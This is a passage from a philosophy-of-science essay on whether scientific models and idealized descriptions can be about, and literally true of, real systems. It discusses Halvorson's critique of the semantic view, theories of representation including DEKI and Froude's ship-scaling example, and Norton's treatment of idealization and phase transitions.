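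Chakravartty's argument concerns the link between models and the world. Halvorson (2011, published 2012), in *What scientific theories could not be*, expressly sets the theoretical hypothesis aside and argues that the collection of models itself loses information that the theory contains. Lutz gives a short version of one of Halvorson's examples, which is easier to follow with ordinary properties filled in. Theory A consists of the single claim that exactly one thing exists. Theory B adds the claim that if this thing is magnetic, it is made of iron. Both theories have the words "magnetic" and "iron" in their vocabulary, but they are clearly different theories.

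| The one thing is | Theory A | Theory B | Structure without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnetic and iron | possible | possible | both properties hold |
| neither | possible | possible | neither property holds |
| iron only | possible | possible | one holds, the other does not |
| magnetic only | possible | impossible | one holds, the other does not |

Theory B rules out the last row. But without the words, the last two rows describe the same structure, an object that has one property and lacks another. Every model of A therefore has an isomorphic partner among the models of B, and vice versa, so someone who had only the structures could not tell the theories apart.

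Halvorson also argues that the semantic view makes the opposite mistake and splits single theories in two. Mathematicians can state the theory of groups with a symbol for multiplication alone, or add symbols for the identity element and for inverses. They regard these as the same theory because the extra symbols can be defined from multiplication. But a model of the first version is a set with one operation, while a model of the second also includes an identity element and an inverse operation, so the two collections have no members in common. Halvorson also cites wave and matrix mechanics, whose models are not isomorphic either. Suppe had used the same pair against the received view.

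Clark Glymour replied in 2013 that logicians don't normally remove the words from their models. A model in logic records which property each word refers to, and with the words included, A and B can be told apart. Halvorson (2013), in *The semantic view, if plausible, is syntactic*, accepted this but thought that it conceded his point. If models include a vocabulary, the semantic view is the received view again, and philosophers can no longer say that a position fails on one view but succeeds on the other. Van Fraassen (2014), in *One or Two Gentle Remarks about Hans Halvorson’s Critique*, answered that he had never meant to "banish language from scientific theorizing", only to turn attention from vocabulary and grammar to models. As Lutz summarizes his reply, Halvorson's examples leave out how a theory relates to the world, so they cannot count against an account that includes it.

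Lutz shows that A and B can be distinguished even without words, provided that each structure keeps its properties in a fixed order. A structure in which only the first property holds then differs from one in which only the second holds. That seems too little to save the language-free version, because somebody still has to know which property comes first, so the order now identifies the properties as the words did. Lutz concludes that the long debate was about "barely anything at all". Ruyant agrees that the two sides can distinguish the same theories, but thinks that both have trouble accounting for how scientists apply theories. He draws on Nancy Cartwright's study of superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Quantum theory supplied only some stock models, which physicists had to adapt and combine using assumptions about superconductors, a term that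 does not belong to quantum theory. If theories are fixed collections of models, it is unclear which collection quantum theory is. The collection is far too large if it includes everything the equations permit, and it keeps growing if it includes only the models that physicists have built.

The near-equivalence of the two views matters more to the universal claim than their remaining differences. If philosophers can treat the same theory as either a set of sentences or a collection of models, then treating it as a collection of models cannot show that science fails to describe real systems. Someone could argue just as well, by treating it as a set of sentences, that science gives us only sentences.

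### If the statement of fit is a model too

A determined defender of the universal claim will say that theoretical hypotheses are models as well. On the substitution reading, the hypothesis that the oscillator model fits the spring in the laboratory then concerns only a further model, in which an imagined oscillator fits an imagined spring. To learn anything about the real spring, a physicist would have to add that this further model fits the real situation. But that is another scientific claim, so it too concerns only a model, and the physicist needs a third statement to connect it to the spring. Because each statement depends on the next for this connection, the series never ends, and no statement in it is about the real spring.

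The mediation reading avoids this regress, because a claim reached through a model can still be about the spring, but it faces a different regress about evidence. A physicist who relies on a model needs some reason to think it fits, and if that reason comes from another model, that model needs support too. This second regress is less serious, because models might support one another, just as someone can tell that a clock is slow by comparing it with several others. The support might also end in observations that don't depend on any model.

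Defenders of the substitution reading can reply that sentences are no better off than models, since the marks "the period is 0.99 seconds" are not about a spring until someone gives them a meaning. This is correct. Lutz reports the result that a set of sentences whose non-logical words all lack an interpretation can at most restrict how many things there are. But this implies that something has to be about the world without help from a further statement, rather than that nothing is.

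Pragmatists explain representation by what people do, and this gives them a good account of what that something is. Giere proposes that representing has the form "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is one or more scientists and W is an aspect of the real world. A model does not represent anything by itself, since everything resembles everything else in countless ways. Scientists represent a spring by picking out certain features of the model and using them to predict the spring's motion. This answers the regress, though Giere did not offer it for that purpose. The physicist connects the model to the spring by hanging a weight from the spring and timing its motion, without first having to state that the connection holds.

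Ruyant's account of models fits well with this. He treats a model as a set of statements with blanks, such as "system S has mass m and period 2π√(m/k)". The statements are neither true nor false until a user fills the blanks with a particular system and its measured values. Similarly, someone who says "It is raining now" refers to a time by speaking at that time, and does not have to add a sentence about what "now" means.

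The pragmatist reply stops the regress, but it does not rescue the substitution reading. The W in Giere's formula is part of the world, so a scientist who uses a model is already dealing with a real system. Scientists who use models also make statements about such systems. After timing the spring, the physicist can state that its period is 0.99 seconds, and a colleague with a better stopwatch can show that this is false. Giere concedes in a note that one can always describe the test of a model as a test of whether some statement about the real weight is true or nearly true. He prefers his own description but admits that he cannot rule out this one.

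Another way to stop the regress is to trace all representation back to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that scientific models represent things because people decide that they do. A salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Thoughts, by contrast, represent things without any such decision, and the philosophy of mind has to explain how. Critics object that stipulation doesn't explain how anyone could learn about Madagascar from a salt shaker. In any case, the view doesn't help a defender of substitution, because if a physicist's thought about the spring is about the spring, the physicist can say what the thought is, and the result is a scientific claim about a real thing.

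### Applying the universal claim to itself

The universal claim is that every scientific claim is a model and none describes a real system directly. This claim is about science, which is part of the world and includes people, laboratories and journals that historians and sociologists study. So one can ask whether the universal claim is itself a model.

Suppose someone asserts, as a plain truth about science, that all scientific claims are models. If this assertion is also a scientific claim, it is a counterexample to itself. Its defender may answer that it is a philosophical claim and so exempt. This answer is consistent, but it implies that philosophers can describe scientists directly while a sociologist who counts the same scientists' publications cannot. It is hard to see why philosophers would have this advantage, especially as the usual evidence for the universal claim consists of facts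 about how scientists work.

Suppose the defender instead offers the view that all scientific claims are models as a model of science. It could then be useful, though it might fit climate research very well and the classification of minerals rather badly. But a model with a limited fit is no reason to deny that a particular scientific claim, such as "this jar holds nitrogen", is about a real jar. The defender would also have to say where the model fits and how well, and that would be a theoretical hypothesis about real scientists.

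Two of the four readings can apply to themselves. The incompleteness reading leaves out nearly everything about science and may still be true, and someone may well have reached the mediation reading by thinking about maps. If the distortion reading is itself a scientific description, it cannot be true, because it would have to misdescribe science. If the substitution reading is scientific, it is only about a model of science, so it could not establish that real scientists never describe real systems. Defenders of the distortion and substitution readings therefore need the exemption for philosophy, and have to justify it.

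Giere considers applying his account of science to itself. He calls it a theory only in the ordinary, loose sense, and says in a note that he does not think it useful, at this stage, to recast it in the form he designed for mature sciences such as physics and biology. This creates no problem for his account, because he never held that statements about real things are only models.

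## What makes a model stand for a particular system

According to Giere's formula, scientists use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose. The formula doesn't explain how they get the model to stand for one thing rather than another. If nothing connected a model with its target, the substitution reading would be correct and scientific claims would be only about models. Philosophers have proposed several connections and found fault with all of them.

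The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised May 2026) sets tests for any such proposal. It has to explain how people can form hypotheses about a target by studying a model of it. It also has to allow for bad models. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, imagine a shipbuilder who doesn't know a ship's shape and uses an empty barrel to model it. The barrel is a poor model, but it is still a model of that ship. The proposal also has to account for the direction of representation, since a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph. Finally, it has to make sense of models whose supposed targets do not exist, such as James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light.

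### Similarity

The oldest idea is that a model represents its target because it resembles it. This explains why people reason from the model to the target, since they can expect the target to share the features they find in the model. But the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance works differently from representation. If the photograph resembles the wing, the wing also resembles the photograph, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. Most things also don't represent themselves, even though everything resembles itself. And because any two things are alike in some way, resemblance alone would make everything represent everything else.

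Counting only similarity in relevant respects and to a relevant degree can answer the last objection, but it still classes too many things as representations. In Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), an ant crawling on sand happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to depict him, and most people would deny that it has drawn his picture. Yet the line resembles him in just the respects that matter for a caricature. Putnam adds that resemblance isn't necessary either, because the printed words "Winston Churchill" represent Churchill without looking like him.

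The restricted version also excludes inaccurate models. Thomson's atom differs from real atoms in relevant respects, so it would not count as a model of atoms. Giere avoided this problem by adding a user, who proposes a theoretical hypothesis about how the model resembles its target. Because that hypothesis can be false, a model can misrepresent its target. But then the user's intentions seem to determine what the model represents, while similarity determines only how accurate it is. Giere called similarity "the most important way, but probably not the only way" for models to represent.

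Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, concludes that similarity is a common means of representing but not what representation consists in. Poznic (2016), in *Representation and similarity*, replies that Suárez's arguments do not refute the intuition that representation involves similarity. The ant example shows that similarity is not enough for representation, but this is compatible with Poznic's reply because similarity could still matter.

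### Matching structures

Many defenders of the semantic view rely on isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between a model and a system that preserves all relations. It suits mathematical science because people can convert truths about the model into claims about any system that matches it. Few philosophers ever held that isomorphism alone makes a model represent a system.

Very different systems can share a structure. An ideal pendulum one metre long has a period of 2.01 seconds. In an ideal circuit with a coil and a capacitor, charge flows back and forth with a period of

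T = 2π√(LC),

where L is now the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance. If LC is 0.102 seconds squared, this period is also 2.01 seconds. The equations have the same form, so their structure cannot settle whether a physicist is modelling a pendulum or a circuit. The history of mathematics makes the same trouble. Mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If a match in structure were enough, Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity in the nineteenth century.

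Isomorphism also holds in both directions, and it requires a perfect match, so an inaccurate model would again not count as a model at all. Some philosophers have therefore turned to looser matchings. A homomorphism may send several objects to one, as when a map shows all the platforms of a station as a single dot. A partial isomorphism leaves some relations open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the billiard-ball model of a gas, in which the masses and velocities of the balls represent those of the atoms, the colours represent nothing, and nobody yet knows whether certain other features represent anything. Partial isomorphism handles what a model omits or leaves undecided well, but it is less clear how it handles distortion, as when physicists model a gas as having infinitely many particles. Every structure also still matches itself under these looser relations,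 so none of them explains why representation runs from model to target.

A further difficulty is that mappings of this kind hold between mathematical structures, and a shoal of fish is a physical thing. Patrick Suppes proposed that the model matches a structure that scientists extract from their data. That would bring back something close to the substitution reading, since claims about summaries of data would replace claims about fish. Van Fraassen answers that, for the person using the model, there is no practical difference between representing the fish and representing the data about them. Other structuralists hold that the shoal itself has a structure, but then they have to say which one, because different descriptions of the shoal yield different structures. Van Fraassen, like Giere, now includes the user in his account, and holds that nothing represents unless someone uses, makes or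 takes it to do so.

### Stipulation

Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that what a model represents depends only on what its makers or users stipulate. They generalize an idea of the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained what speakers mean in terms of what they intend their hearers to believe. In their version, most representations get their ability to represent from a few basic ones, which are typically mental states.

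Callender and Cohen's best example is a signal from the American Revolution, which they take from Longfellow's poem. Joseph Warren and Paul Revere agreed that one lantern in a Boston church tower would mean that the British were coming by land, and two that they were coming by sea. The lanterns resembled neither route. This view can also explain misrepresentation. If Warren had hung one lantern while the British came by sea, it would still have meant that they were coming by land, and Revere would have been misled.

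By the same reasoning, a salt shaker can represent Madagascar, though it wouldn't be very useful for learning geography. Callender and Cohen separate what makes something a representation from what makes it a useful one. An upturned right hand is a convenient map of Michigan because it has roughly the right shape, but a left hand could also represent the state, less conveniently. Scientists could stipulate that live jellyfish represent something, but they don't because jellyfish sting and would be impractical to use. On this view, similarity and isomorphism are practical aids and neither constitutes representation, so philosophers have nothing to settle when they argue over which one does.

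Suppose we stipulate that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar and a pepper mill for Mozambique. Someone could put the shaker to the right of the mill and infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but this inference depends on the arrangement of the objects as well as the stipulation. Callender and Cohen can say that learning from a representation concerns its usefulness. Usefulness is then the interesting part, and they leave most of it unexplained.

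One person's decision is probably not enough either. Boesch (2017) argues in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* that scientists establish what a model represents as a community, through their shared practice. Boesch calls this licensing and uses the Lotka-Volterra equations as a case study. Quentin Ruyant keeps the idea that representation derives from minds but replaces the single decision with sequences of mental states and purposeful behaviour in a community. So Callender and Cohen's larger thesis, that representation derives from minds, could be true even if stipulation alone is not enough. The thesis would be circular, though, if thoughts represented only in the way models do.

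Neither the thesis nor stipulation alone supports the view that all scientific claims are models. According to Callender and Cohen, scientists can have a model of electrons and a model of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Both are representations, but only the model of electrons gives us information about something that exists.

### Inference

Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, also requires that the model itself allow people to draw inferences about the system it stands for. If we stipulate that two pens on a sheet of paper are ships on the sea, anyone can move the pens and work out that the ships may cross paths and collide. We could just as well stipulate that the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, but nobody could work out from that arrangement that the ships may collide.

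Suárez therefore holds that A represents B only if A leads competent and informed users to think of B, which he calls representational force, and allows them to draw specific inferences about B. Representational force depends on use, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring for one group of people and DNA for another. An engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge could serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but it wouldn't be a scientific representation of Edinburgh because it supports no specific inferences about the city.

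A model can represent a system even if it leads a competent user to false conclusions about it. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a royal parade, from which a competent viewer might infer that he is British. He is not, but the photograph is still of him. He calls a representation true if it licenses no false conclusions about its target, and complete if it also licenses every true one. He adds that a model can license true conclusions however little it resembles its target.

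Suárez's account does not explain how the inferences work. Gabriele Contessa objects that this remains mysterious, and the pens show why the objection has some force. A natural explanation is that the pens make a good model because, like ships, they can meet on a flat surface. This explanation appeals to similarity or structure, which Suárez declines to build into his account. He deliberately offers only necessary conditions. In a 2024 book, he defends this choice by comparing representation with truth, about which some philosophers also think there is nothing deep to say.

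Contessa tried to say more, proposing that users interpret a model by pairing each relevant object in it with exactly one in the target. But physicists sometimes rely on a model having infinitely many particles to reason about a system with finitely many, and then no such pairing exists. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord proposed in 2022 that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They count an inference as justified when it is relevant, follows from the model, rests on a suitable interpretation of the model and on measurements of the target, and is undefeated. Critics suspect that the account assumes what it was meant to explain, because anyone who interprets a model's parts in order to study a target already takes them to stand for parts of the target. Sartori argued in 2026 that this objection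 is hard for the proposal to avoid.

### Keys, and a ship one hundredth the size

Translation is central to the account given by Nguyen and Frigg, who also wrote the Stanford entry. They call it DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. A model denotes its target, as a name denotes a person. It also exemplifies some of its own features, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them, as a paint sample does with its colour but not its weight. The user then applies a key, which translates the exemplified features into other features, and imputes at least one of those to the target.

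Their main example is a shipbuilder who needs to know how powerful an engine an ocean liner requires, and tows a 1:100 model through a tank to find out. If the model meets a certain resistance, it is tempting to multiply by 100. This is wrong, and the British engineer William Froude worked out a better method in the nineteenth century. He separated two kinds of resistance:

total resistance = friction + wave-making resistance.

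Friction comes from dragging the hull through the water, and wave-making resistance from pushing water aside. Froude studied friction by towing planks coated with varnish, paraffin wax or tin foil, as well as bare ones, through a tank in Torquay. He arrived at the formula

friction = f × S × V^1.825,

where S is the wetted area of the hull, V is its speed, and f depends on its length and roughness.

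For the waves, he found that model and ship have to produce the same pattern, and that they do not do so at the same speed. A wave on deep water travels at a speed proportional to the square root of its length. To make waves a hundredth as long, the model must therefore go a tenth as fast:

model speed = ship speed × √(1/100) = ship speed × 1/10.

At these corresponding speeds, wave-making resistance is proportional to the weight of water each hull displaces. Displacement grows as the cube of length, so the shipbuilder must multiply the model's wave-making resistance by 100³, or one million, to get the ship's.

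Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that the ship is 200 metres long and has to travel at 10 metres per second. The shipbuilder tows the two-metre model at one metre per second and measures a total resistance of 1.5 newtons. The model has a wetted area of 0.6 square metres, and with f at 2.0 the formula puts its friction at 1.2 newtons. The other 0.3 newtons must come from making waves, which gives 300,000 newtons for the ship. Friction on the ship needs its own calculation. With f at 1.4, because f is lower for longer hulls, this comes to

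1.4 × 6,000 × 10^1.825 ≈ 561,000 newtons.

| Quantity | Model | Ship | Ship divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 m | 200 m | 100 |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 |
| Wetted area | 0.6 m² | 6,000 m² | 10,000 |
| Wave-making resistance | 0.3 N | 300,000 N | 1,000,000 |
| Friction | 1.2 N | 561,000 N | about 468,000 |
| Total resistance | 1.5 N | 861,000 N | about 574,000 |

Multiplying the total resistance by 100 would have given 150 newtons. Overcoming that at 10 metres per second would take 1.5 kilowatts, about the power of an electric kettle. The actual power needed is about 8.6 megawatts, before any losses in the propeller. Multiplying the total by a million would have overestimated the resistance by about 74 per cent, because friction and wave-making resistance grow at different rates.

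The shipbuilder's conclusion, "It meets 861,000 newtons of resistance at 10 metres per second," is plainly about the ship, since the model met only 1.5 newtons. On the substitution reading, the shipbuilder would have to be talking about the model or an imaginary ship, but it is the real ship that needs an engine.

DEKI also explains how Maxwell could model the ether, which doesn't exist. Goodman noticed that "a picture of a unicorn" can describe the kind of picture it is without implying that the unicorn exists. Nguyen and Frigg say likewise that Maxwell made an ether-representation, which represents no actual ether. The way people interpret an object determines what kind of model it is. The economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn turned a machine of pipes and tanks into a model of an economy by treating the flow of water as the flow of money.

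The account's weak point is that almost anything can serve as a key. A shipbuilder who multiplies by 100 also has a key, and satisfies the four conditions as well as Froude did. Millson and Risjord object that DEKI therefore provides no way to distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Nguyen and Frigg would reply that they set out to say what representation is, and that users have to find good keys for themselves. That reply is consistent, but it means that much of what a shipbuilder knows about ships comes from Froude's work on the key and not from the towing tank.

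Nguyen and Frigg also cite the ship as evidence against accounts based on resemblance, because the model and the ship meet such different resistances. This argument goes too far. Froude's conversion works only because the two hulls have the same shape and make the same pattern of waves, so similarity explains why this key is a good one. Their example of litmus paper is stronger, because redness does not resemble acidity. Similarity is therefore one of several good bases for a key, which is roughly the position that emerged from the dispute between Suárez and Poznic.

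### What the accounts have in common

Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, divides accounts into those that emphasize objective relations, such as similarity and isomorphism, and those that emphasize what people do with a representation, and argues that the two only seem to conflict. The ship example supports this. People make the wooden hull stand for a particular liner by using it that way, and they can learn about the liner because the two are related as Froude described. Many recent accounts combine both elements. The Stanford entry names no winner, but it tests rival accounts against conditions that its authors' own account, DEKI, was designed to meet, so its criticisms of those rivals are worth checking.

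The lack of agreement doesn't have to mean that there is no connection, though a defender of the substitution reading might take it that way. Philosophers also disagree about how names come to refer to people, and nobody concludes that names don't refer. The accounts differ on how the connection works, but nearly all of them let the user of a model ascribe something to a real system. Giere's user does it with a hypothesis, Suárez's with an inference, and the shipbuilder with a key. Levy and Toon do without a stand-in and have people imagine things about the real system from the start. Bare stipulation is the main exception. It connects the salt shaker with Madagascar without supplying any claim about the island, though it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

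Indirect methods can therefore produce claims about the world. The ether is the hardest case, because a claim about how Maxwell's ether behaves can be true only of the model. But physicists also claimed that light travels through an ether, and the way light actually travels makes that claim false.

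## Whether descriptions that idealize can be literally true

As the case of the ether shows, a claim can be about something real and still misdescribe it. According to the distortion reading, all scientific descriptions do this. The usual argument for it starts from idealization:

1. Every scientific description idealizes.
2. An idealized description says something false of its system.
3. So no scientific description is literally true.

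The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Both premises are true of much of science, but neither is true of all of it.

### Cartwright's laws and Teller's models

Nancy Cartwright gave the best-known version of the argument in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. One of its essays, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, discusses Newton's law of gravitation,

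F = Gmm′/r²,

where m and m′ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the law is meant to state the force between any two bodies, it is false of bodies that also carry an electric charge. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the electron and the proton is about 2 × 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational one, so the law isn't even roughly right about the total force.

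One repair is to restrict the law to cases where no other forces are at work. Cartwright accepts that the law is then true, but points out that it no longer helps explain cases where several forces act together, which are the cases physicists most want to explain. She concludes that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

Another repair is to say that the law describes only the part of the force due to gravity, and that physicists then add the electric part. Cartwright replies that physicists add forces on paper, and that in nature there is only the total. The philosopher Lewis Creary held the opposite, that the parts are real and the total is not. Cartwright grants that Creary may be right about forces, but thinks his approach fails elsewhere. If only the electric forces in a carbon atom mattered, its ground state would have three energy levels. The electrons' spin splits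 the lowest of these into three, so the atom has five. The original lowest level is not one of the five, so it can't be a real part of the result.

This is a good objection to Creary, but it is still true that the atom would have three levels if only the electric forces mattered. Cartwright agrees, but she objects that nobody has shown how a truth about what would happen explains what does happen. Her argument therefore concerns explanation and covers much less than the universal claim. She allows that many generalizations in biology and engineering state facts, such as a textbook's statement that American knife fish are slender and live in Central and South America. She also rejects Putnam's view that even a remark about cookies burning in the oven fails to represent the facts. She thinks fundamental laws describe idealized objects in models, while more specific laws can be true of real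 cases.

Paul Teller goes further, in work that includes *Twilight of the perfect model model* (2001). In *Rise, and (Impending) Fall of Physics Fundamentalism*, he calls any representation a model if people offer it on the understanding that it is not completely accurate. He holds that all of science produces such models, including the most basic laws of physics. Schrödinger's equation, for example, ignores relativity, and quantum field theory assumes that spacetime is flat.

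But Teller calls the statement that water is H₂O highly imprecise rather than false. He compares this to smudging a sharp but inaccurate picture, which leaves it out of focus but no longer inaccurate. He concludes that people cannot describe nature in a way that is both completely accurate and completely precise. An imprecise statement leaves out detail and may get nothing wrong, so his conclusion is far from the distortion reading and closer to the incompleteness reading.

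### Whether every scientific claim idealizes

The first premise is plausible partly because every description leaves things out, and it is easy to count omission as idealization. On the usual definition of abstraction, leaving something out does not make a description false. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Cartwright, allow that an abstraction can be false if it neglects an important cause.

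Whether leaving something out makes a description false depends on what the speaker implies about it. "Gravity pulls on this pendulum bob with a force of 2.6 newtons" implies nothing about the air. "Gravity and the string are all that act on it" is false, because the air acts on it too. A physicist needs the total force to calculate the bob's motion, so leaving the air out of the calculation amounts to assuming the second statement. Similarly, the law of gravitation is false of charged bodies if it is taken to give the total force on them, but if it is taken to give only gravity's contribution, it merely leaves out the electrical force.

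Many qualitative claims don't idealize. "The heart pumps blood" omits the valves and the rhythm, but it doesn't describe a perfect pump. "DNA is a double helix" is true in the sense biologists normally intend, which is that the DNA in cells usually consists of two strands wound round each other. It would be false if it meant that all DNA always forms a geometric helix, with a constant radius and pitch, because real DNA bends, its strands separate when cells copy it, and some viruses have single-stranded DNA. "Water consists almost entirely of H₂O molecules" is true as it stands, because pure water contains only about one pair of ions for every 550 million molecules.

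Counts and claims of existence are even simpler cases because they need not idealize anything. A carbon atom has exactly six protons. Saying that gallium exists does not require assuming that it is purer or simpler than it is.

Teller's argument in *Pan-Perspectival Realism Explained and Defended* would apply even to these. He argues that the world is too complicated for people to attach their words to specific things, whether the words are "electron" or ordinary words for things they perceive. Nobody can say exactly which molecules belong to a particular heart at a particular moment, but the heart pumps blood wherever we reasonably draw its boundary. And if the argument did show that such claims are never true, it would also apply to remarks about cookies in the oven, so it wouldn't reveal anything special about science.

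### A true statement from a false model

The second premise is easiest to test on the pendulum. Physicists treat the bob as a point, ignore the string's mass and the air, and also simplify the mathematics. The force pulling the bob back is proportional to the sine of the angle θ, but they replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same for small angles. These simplifications give a period of 2.006 seconds for a string one metre long.

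Now suppose that a real pendulum of this length swings out to 20 degrees on each side. At that angle θ is about two per cent larger than sin θ, so the model exaggerates the force and the real bob takes slightly longer to return. With θ in radians, the corrected period is

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072),

which is 0.77 per cent longer, or about 2.021 seconds. The other idealizations matter much less. If the bob is a steel ball four centimetres across on a one-gram string, its size, the weight of the string and the buoyancy of the air each change the period by less than 0.05 per cent.

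"The period of this pendulum is exactly 2.006 seconds" is therefore false, but "the period is within one per cent of 2.006 seconds" is true, because it allows anything from 1.986 to 2.026 seconds. The second statement is about the real pendulum and doesn't imply that the bob is a point or that the room has no air. It would be false if the pendulum swung out to 30 degrees, because the period would then be about 2.041 seconds.

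Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains how the physicist gets from the imaginary pendulum to the real one. He relies on his distinction between approximations, which describe the target itself, and idealizations, which bring in a second system. Norton's example is a body falling through a thin medium that resists its motion slightly. If k measures the resistance, the body's speed after time t is

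v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

For small k and short times, v = gt is a good approximation. When k is 0.01 per second, it gives a speed of 9.81 metres per second after one second, instead of the correct 9.76. The approximation becomes an idealization if we introduce an imaginary body that falls through a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right. In the reverse step, which Norton calls demotion, we discard the imaginary body and keep the inexact description of the real one.

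Demotion changes what the description is about but doesn't make it true, because "this body is falling at exactly 9.81 metres per second" is still false. To make it true, we also have to add a margin of error and have good reason to think it is wide enough. That reason may come from a better calculation, as with the pendulum, or from a stopwatch. Scientists do this routinely when they report a measurement with its uncertainty.

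Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, discusses an apparent counterexample from Teller, the speed of sound in air. This speed depends on temperature, pressure and the mixture of gases, which vary slightly from place to place, so no exact speed is right for a whole room. Elgin infers that to say something true we have to idealize and treat these quantities as uniform. But here too we can say something true by giving a margin, without treating the air as uniform. If the air is dry and its temperature is between 20 and 21 °C everywhere, sound travels at between 343 and 344 metres per second throughout the room.

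A physicist who reports the period of a pendulum, with its uncertainty, is surely making a scientific claim. A defender of the argument might answer that the real scientific claim is the formula, and that the report only applies it. But if such reports are excluded, the conclusion no longer covers every scientific description.

### Infinitely many molecules

Unlike the pendulum's idealizations, which are easy to correct, some idealizations seem impossible to remove. Physicists usually describe boiling and other phase transitions with sudden jumps or kinks in quantities such as density. They calculate these quantities by adding up a contribution from every possible state of the molecules. For a finite number of molecules the sum is smooth, and a true jump appears only when the number goes to infinity. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded, in a passage that Norton quotes, that the existence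 of a phase transition "requires an infinite system". But a litre of water can boil even though it contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Batterman holds that scientists cannot remove some idealizations without dismantling the model. He also takes limits of this kind as signs of emergence, the appearance of behaviour that the theory of the parts would not lead one to expect. If he is right, the distortion reading has a strong case, since physicists would need a falsehood to explain something as familiar as boiling.

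The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield agrees that the behaviour is new, but in *Less is Different* (2010) he denies that this prevents physicists from deriving it from the theory of the parts. In *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011), Butterfield and Bouatta add that a weaker form of the new behaviour already occurs with finitely many parts, and that this form is the physically real one.

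A toy example of Norton's shows how this is possible. Take the function

f(x) = (x/L)^(2n)

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its graph is a smooth valley for every value of n, but as n grows the floor becomes flatter and the walls steeper.

| n | Value at x = 0.9L | Value at x = 1.1L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.0000000007 | 190,000,000 |

As n goes to infinity, the valley becomes a box with vertical walls. The box is an extremely good approximation to the valley when n is large, without assuming that n is ever infinite. Similarly, when water boils, its density falls about 1,600-fold over a temperature range too small to detect, and physicists draw this as a jump.

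Norton also warns against reasoning about an actually infinite system. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2, so using the cylinder as a stand-in for a very long ellipsoid gives the wrong answer. Infinite collections of particles can even violate the conservation of energy. For example, an infinite chain of masses and springs can start moving by itself.

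The experimental evidence favours Butterfield and Norton. The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Norton quotes, reports that experiments on small samples show rounded transitions, as expected with a finite number of particles. Norton adds that finding a true jump in a real substance would refute the theory that matter consists of atoms.

Very different substances behave alike near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly groups particles into larger units, but philosophers still disagree about whether the explanation needs an infinite system. Norton argues that the method uses only the limits of properties of finite systems. Even if he is wrong, the statement that the density of this water fell about 1,600-fold remains true of a finite amount of water.

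### Approximate truth and partial truth

It is natural to call a good theory approximately true even if it isn't exactly true. The meaning of "approximately true" is clear enough for a single number, provided we say how large an error is acceptable, but it is much harder to define for a whole theory.

In 1963, Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. Suppose one theory consists of the claim that the sun has nine planets, and a second adds that the sun is a star. The sun has eight planets, so both theories are false, but the second seems closer to the truth. It doesn't count as closer on Popper's definition, though, because it also has a new false consequence, that the sun has nine planets and is a star. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently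 proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

Counting errors doesn't solve the problem either, because the count depends on the vocabulary. Miller imagined weather that is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, and Bob says it is cold, dry and still, so Ann has made one mistake and Bob three. Now suppose we call the weather "matched" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "paired" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. If we describe the weather by whether it is hot, matched and paired, Ann has made three mistakes and Bob one.

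| | Truth | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot? | yes | no | no |
| Matched? | yes | no | yes |
| Paired? | yes | no | yes |

In these words, Ann has made three mistakes and Bob one, although neither has changed their forecast. Most people would say "rainy" is a more natural word than "matched", but then a definition of approximate truth has to explain what makes a word natural.

Elgin raises the more practical difficulty that scientists call models approximations for several different reasons. Some are slightly off in every case. Others are right in nearly all cases but badly wrong in a few, or right only in the cases scientists care about most. Still others are right about a whole market or gas but wrong about each customer or molecule.

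Almost any falsehood is partially true in the sense of being right about some things and wrong about others. "The moon is made of cheese" implies that the moon is made of something, which is correct. Newton da Costa and Steven French developed a formal version of partial truth that allows for gaps in what people know. Roughly, a statement is partially true if we could fill in the gaps in a way that makes it true without contradicting what is already known. Where nothing is known either way, both a statement and its denial are partially true under this definition.

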